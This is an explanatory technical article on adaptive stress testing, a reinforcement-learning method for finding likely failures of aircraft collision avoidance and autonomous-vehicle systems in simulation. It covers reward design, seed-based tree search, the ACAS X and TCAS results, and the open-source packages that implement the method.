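# Ritchie Lee's adaptive stress testing software and the tools that followed it

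## What adaptive stress testing searches for

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding how a safety-critical system, such as the software that keeps two aircraft apart, is most likely to fail. It runs the system repeatedly in a simulator and uses reinforcement learning to steer the random part of the simulation (wind, sensor noise, what other pilots do) towards plausible failures. Ritchie Lee, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the method during a PhD under Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University, according to NASA's *AdaStress* documentation. Lee, Kochenderfer and three co-authors first described it in 2015. The fullest account is *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in December 2020.

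Four open-source packages implement adaptive stress testing. Lee and colleagues released the first, AdaptiveStressTesting.jl, written in the programming language Julia. Mark Koren and colleagues at Stanford then wrote the AST Toolbox in Python, and Robert Moss, also at Stanford, later wrote POMDPStressTesting.jl in Julia. NASA's AdaStress.jl came last. Lee directed its creation, and its readme lists Rory Lipkis and Adrian Agogino as contacts.

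### Failures too rare to meet and failures too unlikely to matter

Lee's test case was ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing system, TCAS. Mature systems of this kind rarely fail. In one set of about six million simulated encounters between aircraft, ACAS X let roughly one in 5,700 end in a near mid-air collision, so an engineer who ran a thousand random encounters would probably see none. Lee and colleagues gave random sampling and a guided search equal computing time on the same 100 encounters. The guided search found more collisions when given more time, while random sampling found none at any time limit they tried.

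An adversary that controls the other traffic without limit can nearly always cause a crash, for example by swerving an oncoming car into the lane at the last moment, when no controller could avoid it. Such a crash is a real failure, but it teaches the designer very little. Adaptive stress testing (AST) lets the adversary do anything the simulator allows but penalizes it for unlikely actions.

Lee's study of ACAS X, which simulated two aircraft on converging courses, illustrates the main terms. The *simulator* is the program that models both aircraft, their sensors and their pilots, second by second. The *system under test* runs inside the simulator. Here it is ACAS X, which tracks the other aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend. A *disturbance* is a random input from the environment at one time step. Here the disturbances were the pilots' own climbs, turns and changes of speed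 when they were not following an advisory, and a statistical model learned from radar records gave the likelihood of each. The *failure event* is the outcome the user defines as failure, in this case two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The *miss distance* is a user-defined measure of how close a run came to that event. Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

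Miss distance is only a guide, because it doesn't always match the definition of failure. Two aircraft 490 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically are 498 feet from each other, and this counts as a near mid-air collision. If one is directly above the other with 101 feet between them, they are much closer, but there is no failure. The search therefore needs the simulator to report both the distance and whether the failure event occurred.

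### The objective, and a reward to match it

AST looks for the sequence of disturbances that solves this problem:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ being a failure

Here sₜ is the state of the simulator at step t, xₜ is the disturbance at that step, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density that the user's model gives to that disturbance in that state. Lee and colleagues multiply the densities because they assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next. The product, called the *path likelihood*, is used to rank paths, but it is not a probability, since a density can exceed 1. The accuracy of the ranking depends on the user's model.

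The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, so nobody can check them all. Lee therefore recast the problem as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. Such a process has states, actions, a rule for the chance of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Reinforcement learning* algorithms learn by repeated trial which actions bring the largest total reward. They can work without the rule for the next state as long as they can run the process, so they suit a *black box*, a program that a tester can run but not look inside.

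The casting of the parts may surprise a reader who knows reinforcement learning from games or robots. One would expect the learner to fly the aircraft and avoid the collision. In AST the learner, or *solver*, plays the environment and tries to bring the collision about. Its actions are the disturbances, and the collision avoidance system is a fixed part of the world it acts on. (Where the simulator hides its state as well, the solver can pick random-number seeds in place of the disturbances themselves, as the first Julia package does.)

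What remains is to choose rewards whose total is largest on the path that the objective asks for. Lee and colleagues use three:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure event | R_E, a fixed *event reward* of zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure event | −d, where d is the miss distance |
| Any step before the end | log p(x \| s) |

The last row accounts for likelihood. The objective multiplies densities but reinforcement learning adds rewards, so the reward uses the logarithm of each density. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, and the logarithm always increases, so the path with the largest sum also has the largest product. (Lee and colleagues attribute this step to the logarithm's "convexity", but the logarithm is concave, and its curvature is irrelevant here.) They also turn off discounting, the usual practice of counting later rewards for less,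 so that the total still tracks the likelihood. With a discount, an unlikely manoeuvre late in the run would be penalised less than the same manoeuvre early on.

The miss distance helps the solver learn. Early in a search almost every run ends safely, and if all safe runs received the same penalty, the solver would have no information about which ones came closer to failure. A user with no sensible measure of distance can use a large constant penalty instead, but the search will be slower. Every run that ends in failure receives the same R_E, however bad the collision, so once the solver is finding failures it improves only their likelihood.

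### When a near miss outscores a failure

The reward therefore ranks paths that end in failure in the same order as the objective does, but it may rank a path that misses failure above one that reaches it. The objective requires failure, however likely the path is, while the reward combines likelihood and distance from failure in one score, so a higher likelihood can make up for a miss.

The tutorial problem in the POMDPStressTesting notebook, Walk1D, is small enough to show this by hand. A point starts at 0 and moves at each step by a random amount drawn from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A run fails if the point reaches 10 or -10, and the miss distance is the gap to the nearer threshold. The notebook lets a run last 30 steps, but here runs stop after seven, so only about two random runs in 10,000 fail.

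A step of size x has log density −0.919 − x²/2. For seven steps, the total is −7 × 0.919 = −6.43, minus half the sum of their squares. Squares grow quickly, so the most likely way to cover a distance of 10 in seven steps is to split it evenly, into steps of 10/7, or about 1.43. Half the sum of squares is then 7.14, and with R_E = 0 the run scores −13.58, the highest score of any failure. A single step of 10, the equivalent of the swerving car, scores about −50.9.

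If the point takes seven steps of 1, it stops at 7. Half the sum of squares is then only 3.5, the miss distance subtracts another 3, and the total is −6.43 − 3.5 − 3 = −12.93. This is the highest score possible for a run that misses, and it is 0.64 higher than the score of the best failure. A solver that found the optimum would therefore return a run in which nothing went wrong. If R_E is above 0.64, the best failure scores higher.

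In general, a failure with log-likelihood L_F outranks a miss with log-likelihood L_M and miss distance d only if

R_E + d > L_M − L_F

The left-hand side is the gap between the two terminal rewards. Lee and colleagues write that if this gap is large enough, the solver has an incentive to reach a failure before it considers likelihood. Whether the gap is large enough can depend on details that have no bearing on safety. If Walk1D counted distance in half-units, so that every miss distance doubled, the near miss would score lower than the best failure even with R_E = 0. It also scores lower under the notebook's own limit of 30 steps, because a run that survives that long has 0.919 subtracted thirty times, while the best failure still takes just seven steps. One of the notebook's solvers found very nearly that path, with seven steps between 1.26 and 1.65 in size and a log-likelihood that works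 out to −13.62.

The penalty for a miss in the aircraft study was probably larger than it needed to be. One of the study's collision paths had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose natural logarithm is about −40. If the simulator reports distance in feet, a miss by several hundred feet carries a penalty far greater than 40. The same miss measured in nautical miles would carry a much smaller penalty, which might not be enough.

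Later versions of the reward deal with this more bluntly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a failure zero reward and subtracts a large constant for every miss, on top of any distance term. The constant is 10,000 in its example of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and infinite in its account of the aircraft problem. AdaStress.jl calls the event reward an event bonus and sets it to 0 by default. NASA advises making it large enough to offset the total penalty for the least likely series of disturbances that the user would accept. A disturbance five standard deviations from the mean lowers the reward by 12.5 (leaving out the constant 0.919), so 30 such steps in a row lower it by 375, which is the suggested bonus. The same rule would give 87.5 for seven-step Walk1D, where anything over 0.64 is enough. NASA errs on the high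 side because the theory treats failure as "a constraint, rather than a cost".

### How this differs from verification and falsification

Formal verification tries to prove that a safety property holds everywhere in a mathematical model of the system. A successful proof rules out failures in the model. AST can't rule them out, because when a search ends without a collision, the user can't tell whether no collision is reachable from that starting position or the solver missed one. However, AST scales to larger systems. Verification has to account for every possible execution, so analysts often simplify the model or check only part of the system, whereas AST needs only a simulator that runs. Lee's team could therefore use it on ACAS X, which the FAA supplied as a compiled program that didn't expose its internal state.

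Engineers still accept that trade-off for the same reasons. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test a ship's collision avoidance system in a simulator whose components may come from different suppliers, with their workings hidden. They start from Lee's objective and three-part reward, changing only the symbols.

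Falsification is much closer to AST. It also searches simulations for a counterexample instead of attempting a proof, but it ignores how likely the counterexample is. One well-known falsification tool is S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox. Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues write in *S-TaLiRo* that it searches for trajectories of "minimal robustness". Robustness is a number that is positive while a run satisfies its requirement, shrinks as the run nears a violation, and becomes more negative the worse the violation is. Minimizing it therefore leads to the most severe failure. On Walk1D, such a search would move the point as far past 10 as it could, whereas AST's best path stops at exactly 10 because going further would make the path less likely.

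*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition for falsification tools, in which two of the six tools build on S-TaLiRo. It notes that the usual technique stops at the first input that breaks the requirement. In one benchmark, a car's automatic transmission, the throttle may take any value from 0 to 100 and the brake any value from 0 to 325, and an absurd combination of the two counts as much as an everyday one.

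In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) treat finding the most likely failure as a separate task from falsification and from estimating the probability that a system fails, which is the figure that matters for certification. Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure "provides a bound on the likelihood of failures", because every other failure is at most as likely. That is right for any single path, provided the search has found the true maximum (they concede that it can settle on a local one). The bound does not apply to the combined probability of all failing paths. In seven-step Walk1D, two runs in 10,000 fail, but that rate cannot be worked out from the density of the most likely failure, which is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

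## The first Julia package: searching through random seeds

The FAA gave Lee's team a compiled copy of ACAS X, a library with very few controls. A caller could start the library and move it forward one step at a time, passing in sensor readings and receiving advice for the pilot. The library kept an internal record of the encounter between calls, but it had no command to read or save that record or to restore an earlier one.

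This makes searching difficult. If two simulated aircraft come close to each other 20 seconds into an encounter, the natural next step is to go back to, say, second 15 and try other continuations. That requires restoring the whole simulation, including ACAS X, to its state at that point. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) did this without access to the state, by controlling the simulator's random numbers.

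### A simulator that runs on seeds

Simulators usually get their random numbers from a *pseudorandom number generator*, a formula that turns a starting value, the *seed*, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series. If a simulator draws all its random numbers from one generator, setting the seed just before a time step determines every random event in that step.

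Lee's solver therefore chooses seeds instead of disturbances, and each choice is a *seed action*. The simulator needs only three functions:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Initialize | Returns the simulator to the same starting state every time |
| Step(seed) | Sets the generator to the seed, draws a disturbance from the user's model and advances one time step. Returns the density of that disturbance, whether the failure event has occurred, and the miss distance |
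| IsTerminal | Reports whether the run is over, because of a failure or because it has reached the maximum number of steps |

Suppose a run began with the seeds 17, 905 and 42. To return to the moment after the second step, the solver calls Initialize, then Step(17), then Step(905). ACAS X receives the same readings in the same order as before, so its internal record ends up the same too. The solver can then try Step(8) where it previously used Step(42). Because the list [17, 905] always leads to the same state, the solver can use the list to label that state and return to it, without any data on where the aircraft are.

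Replay works only if all the randomness goes through the generator. A component that took random values from the computer's clock would behave differently the second time. Lee and colleagues write that the method requires only the ability to set the simulator's global seed, which they call "generally easy to do". They add that large simulators often consist of many components with their own internal states, and that using seeds spares the user from combining these into one state.

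Step must also report the density of each disturbance, which adds a little work. This was easy in the ACAS X study because the closed component was deterministic and all the randomness came from the pilots' commands, which the team's own simulator drew from a known statistical model. A user whose closed component generates its own random noise would need some way to get the densities out of it.

### Growing a tree of seeds

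The solver is a version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of choices and tries the promising branches more often. The root of the tree is an empty list, which represents the start of the encounter. Each branch adds a seed, and each node is the list of seeds that leads to it. One iteration simulates one complete encounter:

1. The solver calls Initialize and starts at the root.
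2. At each node it reaches in the tree, it checks whether the node has fewer than kN^α seeds, where N counts the visits to the node and k and α are settings. If so, it draws a new seed at random and uses it. This rule is *progressive widening*.
3. If the node already has enough seeds, the solver picks the one with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Here Q is the average reward, from this step to the end of the run, of the earlier runs that used the seed at this node. The number of those runs is n, and c is a setting. This is the *UCT* formula (upper confidence tree).
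4. When the chosen seeds form a list that is not yet in the tree, the solver adds it as a new node. This is *expansion*.
5. From the new node, the solver picks seeds at random until the run ends. This is a *rollout*.
6. The solver goes back along the path and updates Q and n for each seed it chose inside the tree.
7. If the run's total reward is the highest so far, the solver saves the full list of seeds, including those from the rollout.

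The square-root term in the UCT formula favours seeds that the solver has rarely tried. For example, with c = 100, the value Lee's team used, and a node visited 100 times, a seed that averages −300 over 20 runs scores about −252, and one that averages −350 over two runs scores about −198. The solver therefore tries the second seed again despite its worse average. As the solver tries a seed more often, the square-root term shrinks and the seed's average counts for more.

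Progressive widening is necessary because the supply of seeds is practically endless. A solver that tried every seed once before repeating any would never return to a good one, and the search would amount to random sampling. For the two-aircraft encounters, Lee's team set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85 and ran 2,000 iterations. Since 0.5 × 2,000^0.85 is about 320, the root could have about 320 seeds, each visited about six times on average. The solver adds seeds less often as the search goes on, and by the end only about one visit in seven to the root adds a new one.

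Each run lasted at most 50 one-second steps, so a search made at most 100,000 simulator steps. Replay adds no steps to this total, because every iteration starts from the beginning of the encounter anyway and the solver replays a list of seeds by following a branch of the tree.

With so few visits per seed, the tree can't reach far into the encounter unless the search concentrates on a few branches. If the visits were spread evenly, the tree would cover only the first four or five seconds, and random rollouts would supply the other 45. Lee and colleagues expect the best path to come from a rollout. The tree doesn't store rollouts, so the solver keeps a separate record of the best run. Q would be a poor substitute for that record because it is an average. A seed that led to one collision and five wide misses can have a low Q even though it produced the run the user wants.

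### Near collisions in ACAS X

For the two-aircraft test, Lee's team took 100 starting positions from a statistical model of US air traffic and ran one search from each. The simulated sensors had no noise. Pilots always obeyed an advisory after five seconds, or after three seconds if the advisory changed an earlier one. The searches found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters.

In the three-aircraft test, the aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle and headed for its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds without intervention. With 1,000 iterations per search, the team found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The starting positions and number of iterations differed from those in the two-aircraft test, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of adding a third aircraft.

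In the comparison where random sampling found no collisions, the team gave both methods the same amount of time instead of the same number of runs, so the time MCTS spent managing its tree left it less time for runs.

The 18% is not the probability that ACAS X fails, because Lee's team chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision, then searched for pilot behaviour that would cause one. The figure also depends on how long each search runs, and the other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe.

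The designers learned more from the collisions themselves than from the count. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first advisory. One pilot started to climb as instructed, but was by then below the other aircraft, so the climb brought them together. ACAS X reversed its advice, but because of the pilot's delay, the reversal came too late. In other runs, a pilot manoeuvred hard in the wrong direction during the five-second delay before obeying. Lee and colleagues usually found a combination of causes, often a badly timed crossing and turns that brought the aircraft together sooner.

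The three-aircraft searches exposed a fault in how the systems coordinate. ACAS X units exchange messages in pairs, so that two aircraft do not both climb or both descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level and lets them go around it. In some of the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. ACAS X then gave them all the same vertical rate, and they flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. One of these paths had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, several billion times that of another three-aircraft failure in which one aircraft was caught between two others. The search found the fault without being told where to look, but the developers already knew about it and were working on it.

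In another group of failures, two aircraft are flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerates towards the other just before they pass. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer than their model implies, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, and the simulator didn't include those warnings.

### Failures that only one system has

Because ACAS X was to replace TCAS, the FAA also needed to know whether ACAS X would fail in encounters that TCAS handled safely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for such cases directly in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. Lee was then on the research staff of Carnegie Mellon University's Silicon Valley campus.

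Their method, *differential adaptive stress testing*, runs two copies of the simulator, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gives both the same seed at each step. The reward at the end is the usual reward for the ACAS X run minus that for the TCAS run. It is therefore higher when ACAS X fails or comes close to failing, and when TCAS keeps the aircraft far apart. The log densities of both runs count towards the total, as before. The pair behaves like a single simulator that accepts seeds, so the team did not have to change the search algorithm.

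As long as the two systems give the same advice, the same seed produces the same pilot behaviour in both copies. Once their advice differs, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different disturbances. Some of the difference in outcome may then come from what the pilots happened to do rather than from the advice.

The subtraction gives the solver another way to score well without finding a failure. Suppose distances are in feet and the event reward is zero. If ACAS X fails and TCAS keeps the aircraft 1,000 feet apart, the final reward is 1,000. If ACAS X keeps them 600 feet apart and TCAS keeps them 3,000 feet apart, neither system has failed, but the final reward is 2,400. Leaving likelihood aside, the event reward would have to exceed 1,400 for the failure to score higher.

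The team searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with 3,000 iterations each, using a newer ACAS X prototype than in the earlier tests. Each search took three hours on one processor, twice as long as an ordinary search, and all of them together took 8,100 processor-hours. The team kept the ten best paths from each search instead of only the best. They also penalised runs in which a pilot accelerated hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X developers already knew about that failure and wanted to see others.

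Of the resulting 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision under ACAS X. In the reverse test, which searched for failures of TCAS with ACAS X as the baseline, the number was 39:

| System under test | Baseline | Paths with a near collision | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 of 27,000 | 10 of 2,700 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 of 27,000 | 22 of 2,700 |

Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures, because random sampling also favours ACAS X. It is probably better to compare starting positions, since ten paths from the same position are not independent evidence. TCAS failed from more than twice as many starting positions as ACAS X. Neither count shows how often either system fails in service, for the same reasons as before.

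In one case, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS prevented the collision by advising both pilots earlier than ACAS X did. Lee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. ACAS X gives fewer unnecessary alerts because it waits longer, but waiting is riskier when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one large set of simulated encounters, ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS.

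TCAS failed in a head-on encounter between two aircraft at nearly the same altitude. It issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following the advisories brought them back toward the same altitude. TCAS then reversed its advisories, but the pilots responded slowly, so the aircraft crossed a second time and nearly collided as they crossed a third time. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them. Lee and colleagues think its better tracking of the other aircraft's altitude may have helped.

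Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

### What the search gives up by using seeds

Seeds have no meaningful order. Seed 42 might make a pilot turn gently left, while seed 43 makes the same pilot dive. A good result from seed 42 therefore gives no information about seed 43, or about which seeds would produce a slightly sharper left turn. Lee's solver can only repeat a seed or draw another at random, whereas a solver that set the turn rate directly could improve on a good value by trying nearby ones.

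A seed also sets everything random in a step, which in the aircraft simulator includes the speed changes, climbs and turns of every pilot who is free to choose them. If one pilot's behaviour in a step is ideal for causing a collision and the other's is useless, the solver can't keep one and change the other. It also can't apply what it learns about a seed in one branch of the tree to other branches, because the same seed can produce a different disturbance in another state.

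Picking seeds at random is equivalent to drawing disturbances from the user's model, so most of them are plausible, but extreme ones almost never appear. If a disturbance follows a normal distribution, 320 draws have only about a one in fifty chance of including a value more than four standard deviations from the mean. A search of this size would probably miss a failure that depends on such a value at a particular moment.

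A solver can also replay a run without seeds if the simulator is deterministic and accepts disturbances directly. Given the same list of disturbances, the simulator would return to the same state. Using seeds saves the user the work of exposing those inputs, but the search then cannot learn from similar choices.

### The packages and their present state

AdaptiveStressTesting.jl was public by 2018, when Lee and colleagues gave its web address in the differential study. They said they used it for their differential search, so the results for ACAS X against TCAS came from the package. In the later journal article, they call it their implementation of AST but don't say which version, if any, produced the 18 and 25 near collisions in the tests of ACAS X alone.

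A companion package, ASTModels.jl, held models for use with it. Ecosyste.ms' 2024 catalogue entry, *ASTModels.jl*, lists the repository at less than 5 kilobytes, so it can have contained little more than small examples. The package relied on other Julia packages for probability distributions and standard decision problems. Its developers created it and last changed it in about 2018.

ASTModels.jl required Julia 0.6, and AdaptiveStressTesting.jl presumably ran on that version too. Julia 1.0 followed in August 2018 and removed features that older code relied on, so anyone running the models on a current version will probably need to update them first. Development of the method continued in other packages. AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.mcts.AdaptiveStressTesting module* provides a tree search in Python, and Moss (2021) writes that *POMDPStressTesting.jl*, a newer Julia package, builds on AdaptiveStressTesting.jl.

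## The Python AST Toolbox: turning a simulator into a learning environment

A neural network can set disturbances directly, which avoids the limits of seeds, and by 2018 the main libraries for training such networks were in Python. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), first presented in 2018, used one of these libraries, rllab, to test a self-driving car at a pedestrian crossing. The AST Toolbox grew out of this line of research.

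### Deep learning against tree search

The car in their simulator follows a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The car treats a pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stop behind and ignores anyone off the road. Koren and colleagues write that this design is not safe, but they wanted a system with failures to find. At each time step the solver sets six numbers per pedestrian: acceleration in two directions, and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

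Their new solver is a neural network that takes the pedestrians' positions and velocities relative to the car and returns an average value for each disturbance. The solver then draws the actual disturbance at random around that average, so it keeps trying variations. After each batch of runs, an algorithm called trust region policy optimization (TRPO) makes the better variations more likely, while limiting how much the network can change at once. They compared this solver with Lee's Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) over seeds, which had no access to the simulator's state. In the scores below, a value closer to zero is supposed to mean a more likely crash.

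| Scenario | MCTS: simulator steps | MCTS: score | MCTS: score without sensor noise | Network: simulator steps | Network: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from it | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

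Koren and colleagues write that the network needed less than 1% of the steps that MCTS did, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. The MCTS figures are the average number of steps to the first collision over 100 searches, multiplied by 100 to represent the effort of getting a reliable answer. A single search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps on average in the three scenarios. Compared with a single search, the network still needed fewer steps in the first and third scenarios, by factors of about 6 and 16, but more in the second.

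Much of the difference in scores comes from sensor noise. A seed always produces some noise, and the small errors add up over a long run. Without these errors, the two solvers are close in the first scenario. The network did clearly better with two pedestrians, where a seed moves both at once. But it also had the advantages of seeing the simulator's state and setting the disturbances directly, so the experiment doesn't show how much deep learning contributed.

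### From research code to a package

Adaptive Stress Testing's *Tutorial*, which lists Koren, Xiaobai Ma and Saud Alsaif in its 2018 copyright line, documents an early version built on rllab. Users had to write five functions to connect a simulator. The Stanford team later replaced rllab with its successor, Garage, and adopted Gym, OpenAI's standard interface between a learning algorithm and its environment.

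AST Toolbox's *Changelog* (2020) dates the first release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, to 17 May 2020. The second release, on 1 September, fixed one of the solvers and separated the example car simulator from the code that connects it to the Toolbox, which made the example easier to copy. Corso and colleagues point out that the connecting code can call a compiled program or MATLAB, so a simulator doesn't have to be written in Python.

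### Connecting a simulator

A user writes three Python classes, each based on a template in the Toolbox:

| Class | Required functions | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| ASTSimulator | `simulate` | Runs the simulator with a list of disturbances from a given start. Returns the step at which the failure event occurred, or −1 if it did not |
| | `get_reward_info` | Returns whatever the reward depends on, such as the positions of car and pedestrian |
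| | `is_goal` | Reports whether the failure event has occurred |
| ASTReward | `give_reward` | Calculates the reward for one step |
| ASTSpaces | `action_space`, `observation_space` | Set the ranges of the disturbances, and of the start conditions or simulator state |

The Toolbox's own class, ASTEnv, combines the three into a Gym environment. At each step it passes the solver's disturbance to the simulator, checks whether the run is over, calculates the reward and returns it to the solver. The user also writes a runner, a script that creates these objects, chooses a solver and starts training.

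Three switches tell ASTEnv how the simulator works. When `open_loop` is on, the solver must choose every disturbance before the run begins, which suits a simulator that reads its scenario from a file; otherwise, the solver supplies one disturbance at a time. When `blackbox_sim_state` is on, the solver can't see the simulator's state and works from the start conditions and its own earlier choices. Access to the state can speed up learning, but only a simulator that takes disturbances one at a time can provide it. `fixed_init_state` determines whether every run begins in the same state or in one drawn at random from a range.

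The documentation is inconsistent about how the first two switches combine. According to AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.simulators package*, step-by-step control requires a visible state. AST Toolbox's *Tutorial*, which is probably right, gives only the converse rule, that a visible state requires step-by-step control, and its example uses step-by-step control with a hidden state.

Two nominally optional functions, `clone_state` and `restore_state`, save and restore the simulator's state. The Go-Explore and backward algorithm solvers depend on them. A simulator with a closed component can still supply both, because `restore_state` can replay the run from the beginning, much as Lee's team did with ACAS X. In practice, `clone_state` is hardly optional for any solver. AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.envs.ast_env* shows that ASTEnv calls it at every reset and step, whichever solver is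 running.

### The crosswalk tutorial

The tutorial tests the same kind of car as the 2018 experiment. The car starts 35 metres from the crossing at 11.17 metres per second (25 miles per hour), and the pedestrian starts 4 metres from the centre of its lane, walking towards it at 1 metre per second. A run lasts at most 50 steps. The reward has three cases:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car hits the pedestrian | 0 |
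| The run ends without a crash | −100,000 − 10,000 × the remaining distance in metres |
| Any other step | −M, where M measures how unusual the step's disturbances are |

The penalty for a miss is easily large enough to meet the condition on the event reward. Even if every disturbance took its most extreme permitted value for 50 steps, the M terms would total only about 1,080, so every crash scores higher than every miss.

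The tutorial prints sample output for iteration 100, with a best return of about −102, an average of about −1,437 and a worst of −24,631. The code above it could not have produced the worst figure, because it penalises every miss by at least 100,000. The early rllab tutorial has identical output, but its penalty was 10,000 plus 1,000 per metre, so −24,631 would be a miss by about 14.5 metres. A user who runs the current example is therefore unlikely to get these numbers.

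The average return makes the search look much worse than it was. The 80 runs in the batch had a combined return of about −115,000. Each miss lowered the total by at least 10,000, so at most 11 runs missed and at least 69 ended in a crash.

### A score that is not the likelihood

M is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which extends the number of standard deviations from the mean to several disturbances at once. When the disturbances are independent, as in the tutorial, M is found by dividing each one's distance from its mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root. If they are also normally distributed, the log-likelihood of a step is a constant minus M²/2.

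The example code sums M instead of M²/2. This doesn't affect how disturbances rank within one step, but it does affect the ranking over a whole run. Suppose that in one run a pedestrian's acceleration is one standard deviation from its mean in each of two successive steps, and in another it is two standard deviations away in the first step and at the mean in the second. M sums to 2 in both cases, but M²/2 sums to 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so the first is about 2.7 times as likely.

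On Walk1D, the earlier example of a point that must travel a distance of 10, seven equal steps and one huge jump would both get a total penalty of 10, even though the steps are a plausible failure and the jump is an absurd one. The early version, which added up log(1 + M), was worse because it would penalize the seven steps by 6.2 and the jump by only 2.4, so the jump would score better.

Koren and colleagues call M a proxy for the probability, and their papers from 2018 to 2020 all use it in one of these two forms. In those results, a "likelier" crash is one with a lower total, which usually but not always means a higher path likelihood. Users who copy the example can correct it by changing one line to return half the squared distance instead of the distance. They should also turn off discounting, as Lee's team did, by changing the tutorial's setting from 0.99 to 1.

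### Choosing a solver

AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.algos package* lists most of the solvers below. The first row comes from Garage.

| Solver | How it searches | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or TRPO with a recurrent network | Trains a network that chooses disturbances | Problems with a useful miss distance, or with many possible starts |
| MCTS on disturbances | Grows a tree of actual disturbances. One variant picks each new one from a pool of random candidates | Shorter runs, with or without a miss distance |
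| MCTS on seeds | Grows a tree of random seeds, as in the first Julia package | Simulators that a user can control only through seeds |
| Genetic algorithms | Mutate a small population of networks and keep the best. One variant limits how much a mutation changes a network's behaviour | An alternative to training by gradients |
| Go-Explore | Returns to points reached in earlier runs and explores from there | Long runs with no miss distance |
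| Backward algorithm | Starts from a known failure and retrains from its end towards its beginning | Improving a failure, or moving it to another simulator |

The tutorial uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a more recent relative of TRPO, as its solver. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next, because the 2018 solver's network needed the simulator's state as input and had to be retrained for every starting position. The recurrent network receives only the previous disturbance and the start conditions.

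They tested it on the crosswalk, varying five starting conditions: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the car's position, and the speed of each. Splitting each range in half gave 32 regions. A single network trained on the full ranges found crashes from the centre points of 25 regions. Networks of the same type trained separately at each centre point found crashes from 30, feed-forward networks like the one from 2018 from 29, and MCTS from 21.

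The single network found fewer crashes, but their average score was better, at −148 against −236 for the separately trained networks. That average presumably leaves out the seven starts where it found nothing, which may have been the hardest. When Koren and Kochenderfer let it try many starts within each region, it found a crash in all 32, though the other solvers weren't given that choice. Its clearest advantage is that it needs less training. Splitting each range into three would require 243 separately trained networks, while the general one would still need only one training run.

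### Searching without a distance

Without a miss distance, the solver's only guidance in a safe run is the penalty for unusual disturbances. That penalty steers it away from failures, since a mature system fails only when something unusual happens. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tried Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards.

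Go-Explore keeps a pool of points, called cells, that earlier runs reached. Each new run returns to a cell and continues with random disturbances. The algorithm favours cells it has rarely visited or that have led to good results. Koren and Kochenderfer identify a cell by its time step and a rounded version of its latest disturbance. They return to it by replaying the disturbances that led there, so the algorithm doesn't need access to the simulator's state.

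| Scenario | Deep learning | MCTS | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: pedestrian at 4 m, distance included | Crash, best score | Crash | Crash, worst score |
| Medium: pedestrian at 6 m, no distance | None | Crash, best score | Crash |
| Hard: as medium, but 100 steps of half the length | None | None | Crash |

Each solver had 50,000 simulator steps, in 100 batches of 500. The 2018 network had used at least 800,000 steps, with a distance to guide its search. The experiment therefore shows that Go-Explore finds a crash sooner, but the other solvers might have found one with more steps.

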